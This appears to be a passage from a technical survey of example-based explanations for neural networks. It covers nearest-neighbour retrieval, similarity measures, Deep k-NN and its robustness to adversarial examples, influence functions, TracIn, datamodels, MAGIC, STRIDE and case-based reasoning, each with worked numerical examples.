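*TICDA* (2026) applies a last-layer surrogate to tabular models that receive labelled examples with each query instead of training on them. It fits a linear model with a squared penalty to the representations of those examples, so every example contributes to the fitted weights. But the tabular model computes each representation from the whole set of examples, including their labels. As with the original theorem, a method that treats the representations as fixed misses part of each example's effect.

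Other recent surrogates do not assign each example a fixed contribution. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) predicts a network's output from the list of examples it was trained on. For training examples near the boundary between two classes, a group's effect could not be split into separate effects of its members, and a kernel model predicted the output much better than a sum of individual contributions. *Structured Kernel Surrogate Models for Multimodal Attribution* (2026) uses a similar surrogate for examples that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text. It estimates the effect of adding or removing one part of an example while the rest of the training set stays fixed, so the same image can get a different score when the other examples change.

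## Explaining by nearest neighbours in representation space

A doctor who only wants to see patients like Joe doesn't need shares that add up to his score. The simplest method stores the latent representation of every corpus patient, measures how close each one is to Joe's, and shows the closest few. It involves no fitting and works at any layer. But the patients come with a rank instead of a weight, and nothing guarantees that together they account for Joe's representation or his score. (Averaging them gave the weaker baselines in the SimplEx experiments.)

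*Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) describes two problems with this approach. Users are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation if they can't see why it counts as similar, and degrees of similarity are hard to interpret. For example, a doctor who reads that Bill is 0.45 away from Joe can't tell whether that is close.

### Distance, angle and length

The ranking depends on how the user measures closeness, such as by straight-line distance, cosine similarity or the dot product. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two representations, and the dot product multiplies the cosine by both lengths. Suppose the test example is at (0.8, 0.6) and the score for death is again 2 × (first coordinate) − (second coordinate) + 2. The test example then has a score of 3.

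| Example | Latent representation | Distance | Cosine | Dot product | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (1, 1) | 0.45 | 0.99 | 1.4 | 3 |
| E | (1.6, 1.2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 4 |
| F | (6, 0) | 5.23 | 0.80 | 4.8 | 14 |

The nearest neighbour is C by distance, E by cosine similarity and F by dot product. E points in exactly the same direction as the test example but is twice as long. Cosine similarity ignores the difference in length, but the last layer doesn't, so E gets a different score from the test example. F has the highest dot product only because it is so long.

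Dividing every representation by its length makes distance and cosine rank the neighbours in the same order, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. Rescaling a single coordinate can reorder the neighbours, just as it can change corpus weights. For example, A at (1, 0) is closer to the test example than B at (0, 1), but doubling every example's second coordinate makes B closer.

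### Which measures pass basic checks

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared measures of this kind on two image, two text and two tabular datasets. They set three minimum requirements:

- *Model randomisation*: the ranking of training examples should change when an untrained network with random parameters replaces the trained one. Otherwise, the ranking reveals little about what the network learned.
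- *Identical class*: the most similar training example should belong to the class that the network predicts for the test example.
- *Identical subclass*: the researchers merge the original classes at random into two large ones, so that cats and ships might share a label, and train a network to tell only the two large classes apart. The most similar training example for a cat should still be a cat.

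The table gives the average success rates for some of the measures.

| Measure | Randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, raw inputs | Failed | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 57.9% | 28.4% |
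| Influence functions | Passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine of loss gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

For comparison, *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* gives the expected score of a random choice as 1/C for C classes of equal size, which is 10% for the ten digits.

Comparing representations in the last hidden layer is good at finding training examples of the right class, but within a class it does no better than comparing raw inputs. Training a network to give cats and ships the same label does little to keep them apart in its last layer. Earlier layers preserve more of the difference, which probably explains why using all the layers raises the subclass score. They are also closer to the raw input, so the ranking of training examples can be much the same with an untrained network.

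The dot product does badly because of examples like F. Influence functions have the same problem, since their formula is also a dot product, between adjusted loss gradients. On CIFAR-10 photographs, influence functions repeatedly selected a few training images with unusually large gradients, whatever the class of the test image. This is a fair reason not to present the selected images as similar to the test image, but it is weak evidence of how well influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example.

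Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of loss gradients, the only measure that did well on all three tests. Part of its success comes from the examples' labels, which latent distance does not use. They show that for a linear classifier, the part of the gradient that contains the label can never count against a training example of the predicted class. But that part alone scored only about as well as chance on the subclass test, so the rest of the gradient must also carry useful information.

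The identical class test is open to question. Hanawa and colleagues defend it by arguing that users will dismiss an explanation such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog". But if the network predicts that Joe will die and the patient closest to him survived, his doctor should know, because the prediction may be wrong. A measure that always returned patients with the predicted outcome would pass the test but never show the doctor such a case.

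The choice of layer and measure also matters when neighbours help to make the prediction. *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors* (Schneider, 2023) mixed a network's output with its average output for the three nearest training images, which had a total weight of 12%. For one network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, using neighbours from an earlier layer raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points when they were chosen by cosine similarity and by 0.6 when they were chosen by distance. Neighbours chosen by cosine similarity in the last hidden layer added only 0.3. These gains show which neighbours carry extra information about the right answer, but those neighbours may not be the ones that best explain the network's own answer.

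### Neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for neighbours at every layer and treat disagreement among their labels as a warning. Their method works on a trained network:

1. Run the training examples through the network and store the output of every layer.
2. At each layer, find the 75 training examples closest to the test example by cosine similarity.
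3. For each possible label, count the neighbours across all layers that have a *different* label.
4. Make the same count for several hundred held-out examples, using their true labels.
5. For each label, find the share of held-out examples whose count is at least as high as the test example's. Predict the label with the highest share, and report that share as the prediction's *credibility*.

Suppose a network has four layers, so a test digit has 300 neighbours, and 285 of them are sevens and 15 are ones. The count against "seven" is then 15. If 150 of 750 held-out digits have a count of 15 or more, the credibility is 20%. This is low even though 95% of the neighbours are sevens, because most held-out digits have a lower count. Credibility therefore measures how well the training data support a prediction compared with held-out cases, not the probability that the prediction is right.

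The method also reports a *confidence*, one minus the second-highest share. If no held-out digit has a count of 285 or more, "one" gets a share of zero and the confidence in "seven" is 100%, so the digit is an unusual seven with no plausible alternative.

The neighbours' labels decide the prediction, so this method is a new classifier as well as an explanation. It was about as accurate as the original network, scoring 99.1% on digits against the network's 99.2%. When the two disagree about an input, the neighbours explain the new classifier's answer, not the network's.

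Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit classifier images of letters, which it could not classify correctly. The average credibility was 6%, while the average softmax probability of the network's chosen digit was 33%. The low credibility is encouraging. However, the two averages aren't directly comparable, because ordinary test images receive a wide range of credibilities, whereas their softmax probabilities are almost always above 80%.

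Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to investigate a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which an image classifier had labelled "basketball". Earlier researchers had used the photograph as evidence of racial bias. The ten nearest training images within the predicted class showed seven Black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. When they cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket", and the neighbours became white tennis players, mostly dressed in white on green lawns. They concluded that the ball had contributed to the first prediction, perhaps alongside skin colour. The neighbours suggested this explanation, but cropping the image gave better evidence for it, because the neighbours share several features and we can't tell from them which one mattered.

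### The robustness claim

The 2018 paper also presented the method as a defence against *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. One standard attack reduced the digit network's accuracy to 0.7%, but the neighbour classifier still got 94.4% of the altered digits right. An attack targeting the first layer's neighbours succeeded on only 19.6% of digits.

*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) soon overturned this result with a stronger attack. It moved the test image towards many training images of the wrong class at all layers together, whereas the earlier attack matched it to a single training image at the first layer. To use gradients, the new attack replaced the sharp cut-off between neighbours and non-neighbours with a smooth one. Accuracy on digits fell from 98.8% to 17.4%, although no pixel changed by more than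 a fifth of the range from black to white.

Rejecting every image with a credibility below 10% missed 28% of the successful attacks and reduced accuracy on ordinary digits to 91.2%. Some loss is unavoidable, because credibility is a rank among ordinary examples and a 10% threshold can reject up to about a tenth of them. Sitawarin and Wagner still found credibility more useful than softmax probabilities for detecting attacks. It is a reasonable way to flag unfamiliar inputs, but a poor defence against an attacker who knows how the system works.

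### Neighbours that surround the test point

Nearest neighbours can also be redundant. If another patient, Ben, closely resembles Bill, the two may be Joe's nearest neighbours but give the doctor almost the same information. Both lie on the same side of Joe in latent space, so their average does too. Max is farther away but lies in another direction, so he would add more information.

Shekkizhar and Ortega (2020), in *DeepNNK*, select neighbours by how well they jointly reconstruct the test example. Their method, *non-negative kernel regression*, starts with the k nearest training examples and solves

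minimise ‖φ(x) − (θ₁φ(x₁) + … + θ_kφ(x_k))‖², where every θ is at least 0.

Here φ(x) is the position of x in a space where dot products equal a chosen similarity measure, or kernel. Shekkizhar and Ortega use the cosine between latent representations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The method then divides the weights by their total so they sum to one.

Suppose Joe's similarity is 0.90 to Bill, 0.88 to Ben and 0.80 to Max. Bill and Ben have a similarity of 0.99 to each other, and Max has a similarity of 0.60 to both. The method can keep an example alongside another only if its similarity to Joe exceeds the other's similarity to Joe multiplied by the similarity between the two examples. This is the condition for its weight to be positive when the method fits just those two. For Ben and Bill, the product is 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, which is more than 0.88, so the method excludes Ben. For Max and Bill,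 it is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, which is less than 0.80, so the method keeps Max. The fit gives Bill a weight of 0.66 and Max a weight of 0.41, which become 62% and 38% after rescaling.

Geometrically, each selected neighbour creates a boundary, and the method ignores examples beyond it. Together, the boundaries from neighbours in different directions enclose the test point.

Shekkizhar and Ortega tested the method on CIFAR-10 by replacing a network's last layer with a weighted vote of the selected neighbours. As k grew, the error of an ordinary distance-weighted vote rose, while the error of their vote fell slightly and stayed close to the network's. The selected neighbours also revealed near-identical images in the training data. A larger k does little harm because, as in SimplEx, the method can give unhelpful examples zero weight.

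The result is close to a corpus decomposition, but it averages the neighbours' labels instead of their output scores. It also rescales the weights after the search, which can make the match worse. The method is also limited to its initial shortlist. If the 50 patients nearest to Joe are all on one side of him, it can't surround him, even if the corpus contains suitable patients farther away. Shekkizhar and Ortega suggest that the remaining error could reveal a shift in the data, which is what the corpus residual is used for in SimplEx.

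### Comparing reasons instead of representations

In the earlier example, the 65-year-old with a PSA of 20 and the 80-year-old with a PSA of 10 both have h = 20, so any measure based on latent representations treats them as identical.

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, instead compare *contribution vectors*, which list each feature's estimated contribution to the predicted class's score. To estimate a feature's contribution, their method runs the network with that feature at its real value and all the others at their averages. It then reduces double counting between features whose effects overlap in the last hidden layer. The cosine between two contribution vectors measures how similarly the network arrived at the two scores.

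For the first of the two patients above, age contributes 0 and PSA contributes 12. For the second, age contributes 10 and PSA contributes 2. The cosine between (0, 12) and (10, 2) is only 0.20, so this method would not present the men as close matches.

For photographs, Caicedo and colleagues use the channels of the network's final feature map as the features. On a dataset with 200 classes, they compared neighbours found using the network's raw activations with neighbours found using contribution vectors. The average share whose true label matched the predicted class was 65.4% with raw activations and 71.3% with contribution vectors. They call this evidence preliminary. Some of the improvement may arise because they compute the contributions for the predicted class, which builds the prediction into the comparison. The vectors also leave out effects that depend on several features together.

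### Retrieval from a language model's training data

Language models are trained on so much text that even a simple neighbour search becomes difficult. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built such a search for Steerling-8B, a language model designed to be interpretable. Its index covers about 11 billion passages, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers. Compression reduces each vector from 4,096 bytes to 64, but the index still takes up 808 gigabytes. The search examines only a small part of the index for each query.

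The vectors come from a separate, smaller model that Madsen and colleagues used to label the training text with concepts. Those labels helped to train Steerling, but the stored vectors don't depend on what Steerling learned. Closeness in this index therefore shows that two passages have similar representations in the smaller model, not that they do in Steerling or that a retrieved passage caused an output. The paper calls the search "training data attribution", but its abstract describes the result more accurately as "similar training data".

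Madsen and colleagues tested the search with 1,000 passages from the index, and the original passage appeared among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression rarely loses the right vector, but the test doesn't measure whether the other nine results are useful explanations.

### Learning to name a training example

*Provenance Networks* (Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis, 2025) replaces the nearest-neighbour search with a trained branch of the network. The branch has one output for each training example and learns to identify which example is the input. For a new image, the most active output indicates the training image that serves as the explanation.

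A network with only this branch identified 99.7% of its CIFAR-10 training images, but the training image it retrieved for a test image had the right class only 30.3% of the time. When Kayyam and colleagues changed the training target to a different image of the same class half the time, the network identified only 47.3% of its training images, but the retrieved class was right 65.1% of the time. A network with a second branch for the class avoided most of this trade-off, with 83.2% accuracy on classes and 99.4% on training images.

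Kayyam and colleagues write that the system retrieves the training example most likely to have contributed to the prediction, but nothing in the training measures contribution. A new image has no correct index, so the high score on training images doesn't show that the retrieved example is the right one. The two branches also share only their earlier layers, so the example can reflect features that the class branch doesn't use. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more verifiable way to build in tracing, by planting markers in the data or model and looking for them in the output, but a provenance network has no such markers.

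The index branch also grows with the training set. A version for Steerling's index would need 11 billion outputs. Kayyam and colleagues shrank this branch by training on only 30% of the digits. Its output layer needed 70% fewer parameters and the class branch was still 98.9% accurate, but the network can never retrieve the digits that were left out.

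## Influence functions and the effect of removing an example

An *influence function* estimates a patient's leave-one-out effect from the trained network. For Bill, it calculates how far the best parameters would move if Bill counted slightly more or less in training. Corpus weights and nearest neighbours don't measure the leave-one-out effect, and retraining the network without each patient in turn takes too long.

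### The derivation

Let θ be the network's parameters, L(z, θ) the loss on example z, and R(θ) the average loss over the n training examples. Koh and Liang assume that training has found the unique parameters θ̂ that minimize R.

1. Since θ̂ is the minimum, the gradient of R is zero there.
2. Add a small extra weight ε to the loss on one training example, z. The minimum moves by some amount Δ, and the gradient at the new minimum is also zero: ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
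3. For a small move, the first term is approximately HΔ, where H is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of R at θ̂. The gradient in the second term barely changes. This gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
4. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then move by (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. The dot product of this move with the gradient of the test loss gives the change in the test loss:

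change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(z_test, θ̂) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

A positive result means that removing the example would raise the test loss, so the example helps with this prediction. Many papers instead report the effect of *adding* weight to the example, which reverses the sign. A positive score then marks a harmful example, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*.

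A model with one parameter shows how accurate the approximation is. It predicts θ × x, and its loss is half the squared error. Nine training patients have x = 1 and a true value of 2, and the tenth, an outlier, has x = 3 and a true value of 0. The best θ is 1, and H, which here is the average of x², is 1.8. The test patient has x = 2 and a true value of 6, so the prediction is 2 and the loss is 8.

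| Removed patient | Estimated change in θ | True change in θ | Estimated change in test loss | True change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | +0.50 | +1.00 | −4.0 | −6.0 |
| One of the nine | −0.056 | −0.059 | +0.44 | +0.48 |

The estimate is close for an ordinary patient but far too small for the outlier. H still includes the outlier, who supplies half of the curvature, so the formula treats θ as harder to move than it would be without him. In a training set of thousands, a single patient rarely matters this much.

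### What each term contributes

The training gradient measures how strongly an example affects the parameters, and it tends to be large when the loss is high. The test gradient shows whether changing the parameters would affect this prediction.

H⁻¹ accounts for how the other training examples limit changes to the parameters. One example can move the parameters a long way in a direction that hardly affects the loss on the others, but only a little in a direction that would raise the loss on many of them. Koh and Liang left this term out in a test with handwritten 1s and 7s. Without it, every training 7 seemed to help with a test 7, and every training 1 seemed to harm it. Under the full formula, many of the harmful images were also 7s.

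A training example can influence a prediction strongly without resembling the test example. In an experiment with photographs of dogs and fish, some of the training images that most helped a network to recognise a fish were dogs. Koh and Liang also trained a logistic regression model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing all but four of the 24 children from the training data. Three of those four had returned, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children were each 30–40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

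### The cost of the Hessian

The prostate cancer network has about 15,500 parameters, so its Hessian has 240 million entries, which a computer can handle. The Hessian of a network with a billion parameters would have a billion billion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building the Hessian by computing H⁻¹∇L(z_test) directly from products of the Hessian with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They do this once per test example, and then compute only a gradient and a dot product for each training example.

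LiSSA, a common algorithm, starts with the test gradient and repeatedly corrects it, using the curvature from a few randomly chosen training examples at each step. This can take thousands of steps. EK-FAC, a newer algorithm, approximates the curvature of each layer with two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million.

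Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models. However, their analysis assumes that EK-FAC gets the directions of curvature exactly right and errs only in the strength of the curvature along each. Errors in the directions could matter just as much.

### TracIn and datamodels

TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training run. To a first approximation, each training step on Bill lowers the loss on Joe by the step size times the dot product of their gradients. Bill's score is the sum of these products over training. In practice, the sum covers only a few saved versions of the network, as *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) describes.

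TracIn scores a training example by the immediate effect of each training step that used it, but does not account for how later steps built on that effect or undid it. If two training examples are nearly identical, both can get high scores even though removing either one alone would change little.

*Datamodels* instead retrains the network many times. The researcher draws many random subsets of the training data, trains a network on each, and records its output for Joe. The researcher then fits a linear model that predicts this output from a list of ones and zeros showing which examples were in the subset. Bill's coefficient estimates how much including him changes the output, averaged over many different subsets of the other examples.

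This assumes that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of its members' separate effects, an assumption that *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly. Near-twins violate it, as the first section explained.

### Why the formula fails in deep networks

The derivation assumes a single best set of parameters, which deep networks don't have. As the section on corpus weights explained, a hidden unit can often be rescaled without changing any prediction. If the loss has no penalty on large parameters, it is flat along that path, so H has no inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) adds that training usually stops before it reaches an optimum, so H can also have negative curvature.

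To fix this, researchers usually replace H with the *Gauss–Newton Hessian*, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative curvature under standard losses. They then add a small positive number λ, called *damping*, to its diagonal to make it invertible.

In an encouraging early check, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes in loss for a convolutional network that had not converged. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and after deleting each example they continued training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch.

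*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared influence scores with both kinds of retraining on handwritten digits. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The last column is explained below.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from trained parameters | Modified objective |
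|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They deleted only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures are rough. Even so, the scores did not help predict the result of training from scratch.

Bae and colleagues cite earlier work by Basu and colleagues, who found that the accuracy of influence functions also varied with the network's width and depth, the penalty on large parameters, the algorithm for the inverse Hessian and the choice of test example. Both groups found that a stronger penalty improved accuracy, but Bae and colleagues saw no strong effect of depth.

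### An accurate answer to another question

Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining. They divide the difference between the estimate and that effect into five parts. Three arise because the formula describes a different procedure, which starts from the trained parameters, stays close to them because of damping, and leaves out the effect of training for longer. The other two are approximation errors, from treating a curve as a straight line and from solving for H⁻¹ inexactly. The first three parts accounted for most of the difference in every task they tried.

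They then define a procedure that includes those three differences, the *proximal Bregman response function*. It starts from the trained parameters θₛ and minimises

(average change in the training predictions) − (1/n) × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θₛ‖².

The first term penalises changes to the network's predictions on the training set, using a measure derived from the loss. The second pushes the network to do worse on example z, and the third penalises changes to the parameters. The last column of the table shows how well influence scores match the result. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the same interpretation for language models.

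In Joe's case, the score estimates how his prediction would change if someone made the network partly forget Bill while keeping its other predictions as they were. This is useful to an engineer who is looking for mislabelled records and wants to know which records the network has difficulty fitting. It is much less useful to a patient who wants to know what the network would have been like without their data. The match is also close partly because Bae and colleagues designed the new target around the approximations that influence functions already make. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, still says the original form performs poorly in practice.

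### The same outliers for every prediction

Another problem, which accurate estimates would not fix, is that a few training examples with very long gradients can score highly for every test example, as the tests of similarity measures showed.

Nematov and colleagues found that, for a classifier of dogs and fish, influence functions, TracIn and datamodels all repeatedly returned certain training images, mostly ambiguous pictures with a high loss. An engineer may want to see such pictures, but they don't explain why the network recognised a particular fish.

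RelatIF divides each training example's influence by its overall effect on the model. With ten examples per explanation, this raised their average similarity to the test image from 0.52 to 0.68. But it also left out examples that mattered. In a second experiment, Nematov and colleagues planted rules in a set of text messages, such as labelling every French message as spam, and checked how many of the ten examples fell under the relevant rule. The share was 82% for influence functions, 79% for datamodels, 40% for TracIn and 30% for RelatIF. Messages that broke a rule had a high loss because the rule made them hard to fit, so RelatIF ranked them lower.

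### Differentiating through the whole training run

The most accurate recent method does not assume that training reached an optimum. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) treats training as a chain of updates, each of which depends smoothly on the weight of every example in it. The algorithm works backwards from the loss on the test example. At each step, it computes how a small change in each example's weight would have altered that update and, through the later updates, the final loss. Adding up these effects over all steps gives the exact derivative that the classical formula only approximates. Unlike TracIn, the method accounts for everything that happened after each step.

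The standard test is the *linear datamodeling score*. Researchers remove random subsets of the training data, retrain the network on the rest each time, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual test losses. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for older methods. It scored 0.97 for fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B, where the older methods did no better than chance. Its predictions get worse as more data is removed, because it extrapolates linearly from the full dataset.

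These figures are for a narrower question than most earlier work addresses. Ilyas and Engstrom keep the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, so MAGIC predicts what that particular training run would have produced without the removed examples. For each test example, it also takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed to explain many predictions. One backward pass can measure any weighted combination of test examples, so they choose a few informative combinations and estimate the individual scores from those.

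Long training runs are harder to handle. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters that learned arithmetic over 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% at each step as it was computed backward through training. Even at 0.4%, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵³ over the full run, which is more than ordinary computer arithmetic can hold, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative's size prevented the overflow, but the datamodeling score was then only 0.17–0.22. For a larger model with 152 million parameters, the datamodeling score was 0.86–0.99 over 100-step stretches of training.

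They also compared the rankings from runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. The correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09, so an example that mattered a lot in one run was hardly more likely than any other to matter in another. If medical networks behave the same way, even a perfect estimate of how Bill's record affects Joe's result in one training run would be a poor guide to its effect in others. Patterns across types of data were more stable. For instance, arithmetic problems with worked solutions were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful examples in every run.

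### Recovering single effects from groups

Dagli and colleagues aim at pre-training, where neither retraining nor full differentiation is practical. Their method, STRIDE, resembles pooled blood testing, in which a laboratory tests mixtures of samples and works out which few people are infected. It has three steps:

1. Assign the training examples to overlapping groups. The largest experiment had 1,000 groups for 11.4 million examples.
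2. For each group, learn a small adjustment to the model's outputs, computed from its internal activations, that imitates further training on that group. Measure how each adjustment changes the loss on the test example.
3. Find a short list of examples whose separate effects add up to the measured group effects. An L1 penalty drives most of the effects to zero.

STRIDE had the highest datamodeling scores of the methods compared, 0.16–0.18, on language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. On the largest model, it took 10 hours, compared with an estimated 116 for the next-best method. But a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the rankings, which is far too little to justify telling a user that a particular document shaped an answer. On fine-tuning tasks, STRIDE scored 0.16–0.40 and TracIn scored 0.09–0.15.

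Rough scores can still help to clean a dataset, because errors on single examples partly cancel in a large group. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on data in which half the examples were harmless and half were harmful, such as bad medical advice. They replaced the test gradient with the gradient of an internal direction that represents a trait like "evil". Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait. A filter that only measured how strongly each example activated that direction was often competitive, and it took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of about 1,170 seconds.

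### Can ten examples rebuild a gradient?

*Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* tests how well influence scores work for choosing a few training examples as an explanation. Schoenegger and Roth compare a weighted average of the chosen examples' loss gradients with the test example's loss gradient. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, as in SimplEx.

They first find the best weights without any conditions and then move them to the nearest permitted set. This is quick, but it doesn't always give the best permitted weights. The score for a set of k examples is

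10 × log₁₀(average ‖g‖² / average ‖g − ĝ‖²),

where g is the test gradient, ĝ is the weighted average, and the outer averages run over the test examples. The unit is the decibel (dB). At 0 dB, the weighted average is no better than a vector of zeros. At 10 dB the squared error is ten times smaller than that, and at −20 dB it is 100 times larger.

Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on a large set of instructions and answers. They then selected examples from 86,600 training texts to explain each of 1,000 other texts from the same collection. DataInf, a fast approximation of influence functions, and LESS, which compares gradients, ranked the training texts by influence. BM25 ranked them by the words they shared with the text being explained. The table gives the scores for k = 10.

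| Selection | DataInf | LESS | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | −22.9 dB | −22.3 dB | 22.2 dB |
| Highest-ranked, chosen for variety | −19.5 dB | −19.3 dB | 30.0 dB |
| Random | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
| Lowest-ranked | −0.1 dB | −0.1 dB | −1.0 dB |

The second row shows the best result of the paper's own selection strategy, which picks texts from the top 100 to cover as many different kinds of gradient as possible. This helped, but the most influential texts still did far worse than random ones. The *least* influential texts did best of the influence-based choices.

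Schoenegger and Roth explain that removing the least influential texts is least likely to change the prediction, so these texts are the most compatible with it. But removing a text that has nothing to do with the prediction would also leave it unchanged.

### The effect of gradient length

A simpler explanation may be that long gradients lower the score. With k = 1, the only example must have a weight of 1, however badly it fits. If its gradient points in exactly the right direction but is ten times too long, the squared error is 81 times that of the zero vector, and the score is −19 dB. An example with a gradient of zero scores 0 dB, whatever it contains. A text that the model already predicts perfectly has a gradient of zero, so it would score higher than a highly relevant text whose gradient is much too long.

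Gradient length must have played a large part in the real results. A score of −22 or −23 dB means that the weighted average typically differed from the test gradient by 13 or 14 times the test gradient's length. Since a weighted average can't be longer than its longest member, some of the most influential texts must have had gradients at least 12 times as long as a typical test gradient. Schoenegger and Roth scaled the gradients to equal length when they ranked the texts but can't have done so when they scored the sets, because vectors of equal length never score below about −6 dB.

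Scores below 0 dB are therefore poor evidence about relevance. Allowing the weights to sum to less than one would help, because a good fit could then give unhelpful members of the set no weight and would never score below 0 dB. Schoenegger and Roth tried other conditions on the weights and noticed no substantial change in the rankings, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

The high scores for word overlap are harder to dismiss because a gradient's length alone can't produce a close match. At 30 dB, the average differs from the test gradient by only about 3% of that gradient's length. A match this close probably means the collection contains near-copies of many test texts.

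Schoenegger and Roth also tested the score against the effects of training by training each model for one more step on the selected texts. They measured whether this made the model's original answer more likely than a step on random texts did. The correlation with the score was only 0.09 across all selections but 0.58 among those above 0 dB, which they take as evidence that the score is informative once a set is relevant enough.

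The results for each method weaken that conclusion. Above 0 dB, the correlations were 0.48 to 0.53 for word overlap, but −0.06 to −0.42 for DataInf and −0.06 to −0.38 for LESS, which both choose texts by influence. For these two methods, a better score went with slightly less support for the original answer. The check therefore supports the score for texts that share many words with the test text, but not for the influence-based selections it was meant to evaluate.

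## Case-based reasoning and decisions made from past cases

Case-based reasoning systems search their stored cases for every new problem, whereas a standard network makes predictions without looking up any training example. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) give the example of a physician who sees a new patient and remembers one with similar symptoms from two weeks earlier. The physician then starts from the earlier patient's diagnosis and treatment.

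### The four steps

Aamodt and Plaza describe case-based reasoning as a cycle:

1. *Retrieve* the past case or cases most similar to the new problem.
2. *Reuse* what they contain to propose a solution.
3. *Revise* the solution after testing it.
4. *Retain* whatever is likely to help with future problems.

In simple classification, the system reuses a past case by copying its outcome. If Bill is the closest case and he died, the system predicts that Joe will die. Aamodt and Plaza call this trivial and pay more attention to systems that adapt the old solution. If Max's treatment worked but Joe has a weaker heart, a system might lower the dose. It might also repeat the reasoning that led to Max's treatment, using Joe's data.

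CHEF, a program that planned recipes, illustrates revision. It ran each new recipe through a model of cause and effect in cooking. If the recipe failed, CHEF worked out why, added steps to prevent the failure and stored the failure so that later plans could avoid it. In medicine, testing a solution can take months, so the system has to mark the case as unevaluated in the meantime.

Once a case-based reasoning system retains a case, it can use that case on the next problem. A trained network does not retain new cases in this way, because its parameters stay fixed until someone trains it again.

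Case-based reasoning grew out of Roger Schank's work on how memories of earlier situations guide people's thinking. The first system that could be called case-based was Janet Kolodner's CYRUS, from 1983, which answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Edwina Rissland's group used legal precedents to argue both sides of a dispute instead of giving a single answer. From 1990, a case-based system helped Lockheed load an oven that heat-treated aircraft parts. The job had few general rules, and only a handful of experienced people could do it well.

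According to Aamodt and Plaza, a typical case has a richer structure than a list of feature values with a class label. The records used to explain neural networks are usually only lists of this kind. Poché and colleagues note that these explanations also generally use only the retrieval step of case-based reasoning.

### Pairing a network with a case retriever

Caruana and colleagues proposed this use of retrieval in 1999 for a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die (Keane and Kenny, 2019, *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*). The method explained each prediction with the training patient whose hidden-layer values were closest to the new patient's. Caruana and colleagues did not report detailed results or a trial with users.

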